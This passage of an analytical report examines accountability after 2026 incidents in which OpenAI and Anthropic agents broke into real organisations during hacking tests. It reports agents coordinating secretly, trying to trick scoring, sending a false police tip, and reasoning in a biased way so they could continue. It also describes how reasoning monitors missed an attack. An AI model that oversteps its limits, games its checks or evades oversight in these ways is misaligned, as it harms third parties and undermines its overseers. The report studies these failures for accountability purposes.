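| 7 July | No new warning reported | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test |
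| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored | They told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | No new warning reported | OpenAI announced its involvement |

The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI learned of it a week after it ended, when Hugging Face had already told the public.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw that agents were leaving each other messages, although the agents were supposed to work separately. The responders on 27 June saw this too. But the leaders in charge of incident response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They saw the problem as a security flaw in one service. Their staff closed the flaw, told the software's maker about it the next day, and rebuilt the service. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

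Blameless reviews are supposed to stop people hiding what they know, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone hid these signs out of fear. On 27 June staff noticed the activity, investigated it and gave an opinion. The information did not reach the people who needed it before the restart, and OpenAI has not explained where it stopped.

### The first announcement

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement one day after its staff discovered it. California's reporting law may or may not have required the announcement. In the headline, OpenAI wrote that the two companies would "partner to address" a security incident. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems, and called its own findings preliminary.

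It also claimed that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. But the claim came directly after a description of the attack on Hugging Face, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had detected that attack while it was happening. The think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out within a week that OpenAI apparently had not known about the breach until Hugging Face described it publicly.

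The announcement did not satisfy outsiders such as Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, who called it public relations first and "a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI then promised a technical report but gave no date.

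Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had thanked OpenAI in the announcement for its collaboration. Four days later he called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had asked OpenAI's executives to release details of the attack for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing for building cyber defences.

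OpenAI helped with Hugging Face's postmortem and gave the company access to a restricted programme for security work. It mentioned no payment in either its July announcement or the blog post that accompanied its August report. Delangue's request was more about preventing the next attack than about Hugging Face's losses, so even if OpenAI had fully agreed to it, that would not have settled what it owed the company for the break-in.

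### Roles without names

OpenAI's report refers to "an internal team", "responders", "on-call response staff" and "leaders responsible for incident detection and response". It names none of them, which is normal for a blameless postmortem, but it also describes roles more vaguely when the decisions are more important.

The clearest human judgement in the report is the advice given on 27 June by the on-call staff, who were frontline staff. OpenAI did not identify whom they advised or who had the authority to stop the test. The leaders appear mainly as people who did not know about the message board. The report does not name anyone as responsible for the restart, and says only that the tests "resumed on July 7". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post published with the report, at least uses "we restarted".

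Whoever approved the restart had more warning than the on-call staff, because responders had just found that agents had taken over an internal service. A reader looking for someone to blame would still choose the on-call staff, because theirs is the only mistaken judgement that the report links to a particular job. A report meant to blame nobody could therefore leave frontline staff in something like Elish's moral crumple zone.

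The two documents also differ on how serious the missed warnings were. The report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have", an admission that staff ought to have acted sooner, not just that they might have. The blog post adds that weaknesses in how OpenAI passed on and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident.

Both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", which is a reasonable caution because nobody on 27 June could have been expected to predict a break-in at Hugging Face. But responders did not need hindsight to know that agents were using an internal service in a way nobody had intended, because they found this out that day, and hindsight is an even weaker excuse by 7 July.

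OpenAI described the report as technical and left its response to the warnings for a separate review, which was still under way in August. The postponed subject mattered most for accountability because it covers who heard each warning and what they did about it. OpenAI has since published a framework for disclosing incidents.

OpenAI's outside counsel also helped with the response from early on, and the experts hired to assist the lawyers included CrowdStrike, the company behind the 2024 outage. Companies often organise investigations this way after a break-in, and it does not show that OpenAI was hiding anything. But legal privilege may cover what those experts wrote for the lawyers.

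### What OpenAI promised to change

Most of the planned repairs are technical, such as stronger barriers between tests and the internet. Several concern people and their authority:

- OpenAI will set levels of severity that determine when staff must pass on a concern.
- It will specify which teams have to respond.
- It will make clear who can stop a run, who decides whether to notify outsiders, and who can approve a restart.
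- Automatic monitors will read the models' written reasoning and alert researchers and security staff to dangerous behaviour.
- After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule is the more promising change because it requires staff to have a reason to continue a test, whereas in June tests apparently continued by default.

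The rule may still have a gap. In June, responders correctly traced the alert to a test in which agents were supposed to try hacking. Someone could call a similar alert a false positive today because the agents were only doing what the test required. Whether the rule would have stopped that run depends on how OpenAI defines a false positive and a severe alert, and in August it was still developing the severity levels.

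OpenAI gave no deadlines or named owners for its changes to incident response, so, like GitLab's list, they fall short of the standard in Google's workbook. CrowdStrike had at least given its customers dates. OpenAI did, however, shut down the model behind most of the activity, pause some training and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, which it said caused significant delays to its research.

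### The outside review

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day as OpenAI's report. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

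The review improved the public's understanding of the agents. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the required answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. In its own August report, OpenAI still emphasised the search for solutions. The company invited the reviewers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps, which a company that only wanted an endorsement would have been less likely to do.

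But readers can't use the review to answer questions about OpenAI's management. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the warning in late May and the company's response after Hugging Face's announcement. Nearly all the records that the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the design of the test. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the reviewers did not assess the advice on 27 June or the decision to restart.

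OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The reviewers said that, except where noted, these restrictions left out nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made some changes in response.

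The reviewers acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This concern affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions. The admission makes their report more trustworthy, but it also shows the weakness of relying on invitations, which the NTSB did not need when it investigated Uber.

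More than a thousand records were too long for the three reviewers to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. The reviewers found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR had earlier called for deeper access than this. The Decoder reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and suggested experiments that remove parts of the data to see what caused the behaviour. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The question of a wider pattern matters because, according to CNAS, an OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while".

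The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mostly to understand the agents and the data. For comparison, Cruise's law firm interviewed 88 people and reconstructed who knew what before each meeting with regulators. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about the weeks before the breach.

### What reporters found missing

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. The report also lacked the code and direct evidence that Hugging Face had included in its shorter postmortem, and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier.

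Some of this was available elsewhere. OpenAI's blog post quoted several messages, and Wijk and colleagues described the instructions in general terms. According to them, the instructions told agents to complete each task in one specified way and warned the agents that they would fail if they used another. The exact wording would still be useful, because writing the instructions was one of the human decisions that shaped the test. OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about the instructions.

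### The objection to "rogue" agents

Within days of the announcement, people complained that talk of misbehaving machines was hiding OpenAI's conduct. The National (2026) quoted a widely shared LinkedIn post whose writer had expected someone to go to prison, but saw the press discussing "rogue" models instead of what the company had done.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) develop this into an argument about how officials should investigate. They write that an agent's output results from processes and decisions made by people. OpenAI's managers chose the goals and the safeguards, even if nobody approved each of the agents' actions. In a longer report published by Princeton University's technology policy centre, they treat the breach as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible.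 An investigator who begins by asking why the model misbehaved may accept the company's preferred story that the event was too new and strange for anyone to have prevented.

They support this with a timeline drawn mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures. It covers the 64 days from the team's observation on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last running copy of a model from the same family. They say that staff ignored the first warning and overrode the second, and that managers then resumed the tests after a serious compromise.

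The timeline supports Nguyen and colleagues' main point but overstates some details. OpenAI began stopping the test itself on 19 July, 54 days after the first observation. It did not disclose what the team did in late May, so "ignored" is a guess. Nguyen and colleagues also link the 27 June alert to 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents, but Wijk and colleagues counted those messages on a later message board, between 8 and 13 July. So the responders in June had not seen activity on that board when they gave their advice.

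Their claim that nothing suggests the agents were uncontrollable is also too strong. The agents got out again by the day after OpenAI restarted the tests, using weaknesses the company did not know about. OpenAI could have controlled them by leaving the tests off, but it is less clear that it could have run the same tests safely with the safeguards it had. This doubt is a reason to question the restart rather than excuse it.

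The decision to restart needs explaining, and so does OpenAI's decision to run the tests without the protections it gives its customers. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Uber had similarly turned off Volvo's emergency brakes while testing its own software. Each company had a reason to remove a safeguard, but then needed another in its place. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. Talk of a rogue agent makes it easy to forget to ask who had authority over that choice.

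### The case for OpenAI's account

OpenAI can make a strong case against punishing individuals. In a test of hacking ability, a security alert about hacking looks like the test working normally. Many competent responders would probably have traced the 27 June alert to the test and let the test continue. If so, the on-call staff pass Reason's substitution test. OpenAI has not disclosed how often such alerts occurred or what its rules required staff to do about them, but if the rules did not cover them, a new person on the same shift might well have given the same advice.

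The company also argues that the behaviour did not fit its existing categories. Security staff knew how to deal with an intruder or a broken service, while researchers studied whether models pursued goals that nobody had given them. Agents coordinating in secret were a problem for both groups, but no procedure reliably brought them together. Clear authority to stop a run and a shared process for judging warnings would address that gap, whereas dismissing the person on call would not.

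The agents' behaviour also needs explaining. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during the main model's training. A company that investigated only its managers would leave those causes in place and might train another model with the same habits.

OpenAI deserves credit for its candour too. It volunteered the team's observation in May, the advice in June and the restart in July, and Nguyen and colleagues could build their case against it largely because of those disclosures. Eight states later used the company's admissions in their lawsuit. If critics treat each disclosed mistake as proof of guilt, other companies may disclose fewer mistakes.

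These arguments are a much stronger defense of the on-call staff than of OpenAI's leaders. Parker and Davies base responsibility on foresight and control, and the people who set the terms of the tests and approved the restart had the most of both. They knew the models might be skilled hackers, since the tests were meant to find that out, and they could have kept the tests off for longer. A full systems-focused account would describe their choices and the pressures on them, including any deadline. OpenAI could do that without naming or dismissing anyone. Its report instead tends to stop at "processes" and leave out the decisions of the people who designed them.

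Two OpenAI safety bodies, a staff group and a board committee, reviewed the company's investigation and repairs. It is unclear whether either had approved the test conditions beforehand. If one had, it was partly reviewing its own decision.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI has not announced that it disciplined anyone over the warnings or the restart. But about five weeks after it published the report, news broke that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the breach, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

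OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust their work required. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations but gave no specifics. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company publicly defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". OpenAI did not link them to the Hugging Face breach or to METR.

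The three believe that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). Korbak said the company told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

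Korbak, Wang and Balesni also answered the company together in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

Both sides may be describing real events. A researcher could have told METR more than the written rules allowed while believing that the job required it and that colleagues did the same. Marx would ask whether the rule was clear, whether people usually followed it, and whether the researcher knew about the risk. If managers had tolerated the habit, the researcher would need coaching, but knowingly leaking secrets could justify dismissal. Nobody outside OpenAI can apply these tests, because the company has disclosed neither the rules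 nor what the three did.

Nguyen and colleagues called it "telling" that OpenAI had fired researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes. In doing so, they took the researchers' side in a dispute that no court or regulator is known to have settled. The timing of the firings and the roles of two of the researchers are good reasons to investigate, but they do not show OpenAI's motive.

### What the dismissals may do to candour

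Allspaw worried that punishing an engineer for a mistake would make other engineers hide theirs. The dismissals raise a related worry about the people who investigate mistakes. An employee who knows only what the public knows could conclude that giving poor advice during an incident is safer than speaking freely to an outside reviewer afterwards. That conclusion might be wrong, but OpenAI has not given its reasons for the dismissals, so staff have little evidence against it.

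Uncertainty makes this worse. Researchers who have to guess what they may tell METR will hold back some information they could have shared safely, or ask a lawyer before answering. Korbak and colleagues similarly wrote that if normal conduct had become grounds for dismissal, everyone was "left guessing where the line is".

They also reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak up. They were well placed to hear this, but they had lost their jobs and were arguing against the company. OpenAI disputed their account, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covered its response to the claim that safety staff would now fear raising concerns. As with the nurses' warnings after Vaught's conviction, predicting that people will stay silent does not show that they did. Better evidence would be how many concerns staff raise internally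 before and after October, and whether METR gets the same access and equally open answers after the next incident.

The dismissals could conceivably help outside review if OpenAI's version is right. METR got more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' reasoning, though many had gaps. A company will share such material only if it trusts the people handling it, and someone who leaked secrets could make managers less willing to let reviewers in. OpenAI could reduce the damage under either version by publishing clear rules for talking to outside reviewers and promising not to punish staff who follow them.

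### The official inquiries

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the behaviour. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models' risks. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that, in response, a company spokesman pointed to the investigation and report that OpenAI had already completed.

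The report does not settle Hawley's charge. For Marx, a person is reckless only if they choose to run a serious risk, and OpenAI says its leaders did not understand the risk. The company's internal messages from 27 June to 7 July could show whether anyone had explained it to them.

Other officials can demand such records. California's attorney general issued a subpoena after several incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). Delaware's justice department also issued one, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2 November 2026). Delaware had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier. Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by a coalition of state attorneys general, the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana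 and Florida, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

Criminal charges over the break-in look less likely. Hutchins pointed out that hacking is a crime only when done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to find a person who knew what the agents were doing, whereas in Vasquez's case they had video of the driver looking away from the road.

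None of these inquiries is known to have published findings by early December 2026. If they follow Nguyen and colleagues' advice, they will start by identifying who received the warnings in May and June and who approved the restart in July.

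## What AI developers disclose when no law requires it

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. It published the findings on 30 July and reported further incidents in September and October. Few outsiders could have exposed most of these incidents, so the reports show what a developer will volunteer when it could probably have kept quiet.

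### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began searching test runs for break-ins on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day they had found three break-ins among 141,006 runs. On 27 July the company told Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and contacted the affected organisations. It could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed anything.

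Each test asked Claude to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. One model got into a company's database, which held several hundred rows of real data. Another uploaded malicious software to a public library, where 15 real systems ran it, and then used stolen login details to enter a security company's systems. The third broke into a company's application but stopped after working out that the target was real.

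The search missed a break-in from January. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, the research group that also helped review the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, after widening the search to about 481 million records of its models' work. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

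A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic presented the report as part of an effort to publish such findings more often. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a government statement that the company discovered the incidents in late September. The article also reports that one of Anthropic's models sent the State Department 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed.

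| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August |
| Break-ins by three other Claude models | April or later | 24 July |
| One visa application | May | Late September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September |
| 19 visa applications | August | Late September |

Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. It contacted the victims in the July findings within three days, and the bodies involved in the October report within about two weeks. Fear of punishment, which Allspaw thought made engineers hide mistakes, does not seem to explain the delay, because the evidence was in records that nobody had read.

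Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that its large security drive had overlooked tests of its models, especially those run by outside firms. The company had begun the drive in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, privacy and reliability work. It watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but usually had software review only a sample of the records afterwards.

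Outsiders prompted both of the searches that found break-ins. OpenAI's announcement led to the first. Anthropic then found a gap in that search while working out which records to give METR, which led to the second, so METR's review was useful before METR had read anything.

These searches may have missed some incidents. Anthropic tested one kind of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the most worrying break-in, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. The larger search found all four known incidents, which is evidence that it would catch similar ones, but weaker evidence that it would catch kinds of incident nobody had thought to look for.

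### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic was using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in and submitted the site's tip form. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember someone in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

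The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In their statement, the police said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

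*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the police were also angry about the delay. The Business Times quoted them as calling it "unacceptable". Anthropic could reply that it had known about the tip for only a week or two, but that would not help the police much. If a detective had received the tip in July, they could have spent weeks looking for a person who did not exist, or suspected an innocent person who happened to fit the description.

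Anthropic described the real-world impact of the October cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, a spam filter helped limit the impact. By Marx's rule that outcomes should not count, the tip was as serious as one that sent detectives to someone's door.

Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That description does not obviously fit the tip, because the model's task was to do things on webpages and it submitted the tip on a webpage. Somebody at Anthropic had chosen to let it practise on random live sites, some of which were bound to have forms that real people read. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which is the stronger remedy because it does not depend on the training working.

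### Dividing responsibility between the company, its partner and the model

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the way the tests were set up. It attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and wrote that either side could have caught the problem by checking the connection beforehand or reading the records more thoroughly. In this account, Claude misunderstood its surroundings because its instructions were wrong. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend).

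Anthropic then wrote that, in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is an unusual use of the idea, because Anthropic was sparing another company from blame, while blameless reviews at Etsy and Google protect engineers from their employer. Anthropic was offering to do the repairs without arguing about whose fault the misunderstanding had been.

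That is a sensible way to get repairs done quickly. But "as if" is not an acceptance of responsibility, and the sentence covers only the fixes. A victim seeking compensation would still need to know which of the two companies had promised to keep the test machines offline, and which had failed to check. Anthropic did not explain this. It wrote that it was working to "remediate" the damage with the two organisations it had reached, but did not mention money.

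The offer also left Irregular in an awkward position. While Irregular was still conducting its own investigation, Anthropic named the firm and listed things it could have done better. Readers therefore got only Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

By September Anthropic had changed its view of the model. Its staff reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence to see whether Claude would behave differently. In the malicious software incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this "biased reasoning". It also identified "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

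Anthropic had said in July that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, and was cautiously optimistic as a result. In the new analysis, staff reran that incident from various points, and the model usually kept attacking. Anthropic acknowledged that the original outcome may have been lucky, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

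Anthropic said it made the earlier mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. This is a fair excuse, since the affected organisations needed to know at once and the July report had promised corrections if details changed. Cruise, by contrast, never corrected the press statement that left out the dragging. But a first report usually gets the most attention, and Anthropic had used the July report to draw four favourable contrasts between itself and OpenAI, two of which its later findings undermined.

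Nguyen and colleagues complained that coverage of OpenAI's "rogue" agents could excuse managers by blaming the model. That complaint would be harder to make about Anthropic's reports as a whole.

 

A company that sells models has little to gain from announcing that they are reckless, but the August post also described a management failure that may have led to the reckless behaviour. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than its systems could vet them. Some of the exercises rewarded cheating, and the company suspects these contributed to the break-ins. In April it stopped changing the exercises for about a month, and it found problems in more than a tenth of those it was using.

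This is franker than anything in CrowdStrike's analysis, but Anthropic did not say who set the pace or whether anyone objected. It did disclose that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty exercises as false positives, much as OpenAI's on-call staff had advised letting a test continue.

Marx's idea of recklessness does not apply well to a model. A hospital can suspend a reckless surgeon, and the threat of suspension may deter others, but a developer can only retrain or withdraw a model. Parker and Davies's conditions of foresight and control are more useful here, and they place responsibility on people. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports on its models, yet it ran models without their usual safeguards against hacking and relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the test machines. Whoever approved that arrangement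 probably bears more responsibility than whoever left the connection open.

### Whether the repairs went far enough

Anthropic now asks outside testers to cut test machines off from the internet by default and to verify this before every test. It also asks them to tell the model which systems it may attack, and to monitor each run so that they can end it if the model goes beyond those systems. In Anthropic's own tests, new software blocks suspicious actions before they take effect and alerts a person. By the standards of hospital safety specialists, this software is a strong remedy and a clearer instruction to the model is a weak one.

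Anthropic's first repairs focused on hacking tests and high-risk training. The 19 visa applications were sent in August, after Anthropic had published its July report and while it was strengthening its defences. The company had spent the summer looking mainly for break-ins. The applications were discovered shortly after a wider search, which may have led to the discovery.

### Who goes unnamed

Anthropic named Irregular but none of the organisations that Claude broke into. It withheld most of the July records to protect those organisations. In October it said it had left out their names because they had asked it to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have.

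These are good reasons, and an organisation that has just had a break-in should not have to face publicity as well. But anonymity disadvantages people further from the incident. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had gained access to a company's database. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The users cannot tell from either report that the data was theirs, so they depend on the unnamed company to tell them.

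Leaving victims unnamed also makes the reports harder to check, because nobody can ask them whether Anthropic described the damage accurately or did enough to repair it. The October cases were easier to check because two of the public bodies involved provided information themselves. Philadelphia's police confirmed the date of the tip and what happened to it, and a State Department official supplied the number of visa applications.

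Anthropic's July report also leaves staff unnamed, as one would expect in a blameless review, but it does not identify them by role either. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach distinguished on-call staff from the leaders of incident response, whereas Anthropic attributed the crucial misunderstanding to "us and our evaluation partner". A reader cannot tell whether checking the connection was the job of one person, several people or nobody.

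METR may be able to find out. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR is allowed to examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff have written permission to give it confidential information. OpenAI's reviewers had less time and a narrower scope. That permission should also spare Anthropic's staff the guesswork that Korbak and his colleagues described at OpenAI, but it does not guarantee that METR can publish everything it learns.

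### When the tester publishes first

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on 4 August about its own incident with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 test runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time, and has since stopped doing so.

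Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report on AISI's website. The public could therefore compare accounts from different organisations, which it could not do with Anthropic and Irregular. AISI has a public role and no product to sell, while a commercial testing firm like Irregular may hesitate to publish a report that embarrasses a client.

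A developer and its tester, like Denmark's pilots and controllers, cannot count on each other's silence. Each has more reason to be accurate about the division of blame when it knows the other may publish. Contracts could give both sides the right to publish after an incident, as long as they protect the victims' details.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI adopted formal disclosure rules after outsiders exposed an undisclosed incident. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure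 rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It promised to publish a framework within weeks.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. It covers which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will investigate and disclose them, and what each report will include. OpenAI also released six reports with the framework about unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, noted that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

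The internal process may matter more than rules about publication, because such rules would not have gotten the early warnings of the Hugging Face breach to the people at OpenAI who needed them. A public framework still makes silence harder to defend, because outsiders who discover an incident can ask why OpenAI did not report it under its own criteria.

But the framework is voluntary. OpenAI wrote the criteria and can change them, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has left out an incident. The framework also covers model behaviour, so it excludes decisions such as restarting the tests on 7 July. That decision was not misalignment, but it may have done as much to cause the breach as anything the agents did. A framework for reporting incidents in general would need to cover such decisions.

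### How far to generalise from these reports

Anthropic's reports are unusual among the AI cases because the company found most of the incidents first. Outsiders learned of Grok's strange answers, the Hugging Face breach and the Cruise dragging before the companies responsible announced them, so those companies could choose how much to explain but not whether the public would hear about them.

Anthropic seems to have had more choice. The organisations it reached in July had noticed nothing, so on the simple model of an air traffic controller's decision, the small chance of discovery was a reason to stay silent. But Irregular knew about the July incidents, METR was likely to see the records, and a company that presents itself as careful would have looked much worse if someone else had revealed the incidents. Anthropic also supports an industry-wide agreement to slow the development of advanced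 AI, and cited the incidents as a reason for one. None of this makes the disclosures insincere, but a company with a different reputation and different aims might have stayed silent.

The known cases also don't show what share of incidents companies disclose, because the count omits incidents that no outsider discovered and no company volunteered. The DSEwiki posts would have been among those omitted if a few researchers had not examined an obscure website's history. Even a developer that wants to be open can report only what it has found, and Anthropic needed three rounds of disclosure to report as much as it did.

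The White House responded to the October report by telling AI companies that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional". Curi and colleagues pointed out that the White House did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

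## Reporting laws, legal privilege and safe harbours

When a company writes down why it failed, the people it harmed may later use the document in court. Lawyers therefore influence what companies put in writing after an incident, and sometimes whether they write anything. Several governments have passed laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, but a company can comply while explaining very little.

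### The Capital One ruling

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. The next day it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Companies use this arrangement to bring an investigation under legal privilege. American law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with experts the lawyers hire. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can usually get computer logs but not the expert's explanation of them.

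Mandiant's report, finished that September, contained a timeline, an analysis of which defences had failed, and steps Capital One should take. Customers suing the bank asked for the report. The bank refused, citing the work-product doctrine, but a magistrate judge ordered it to hand the report over. A district court upheld the order on 25 June 2020, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

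The court considered whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report if nobody had been likely to sue, and Capital One could not show that the report would have been different. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, and the work under the new agreement was virtually identical, according to JD Supra. Capital One had also shared the report widely, including with about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm (Willkie, 2020).

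The ruling gave the bank's customers the best available account of how the bank had lost their data. But other companies learned from it that sharing a report with regulators and the engineers who must fix the problem makes the report more useful but also harder to keep from plaintiffs.

### What investigators stopped writing down

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) examines how lawyers manage investigations of cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers they interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to write one.

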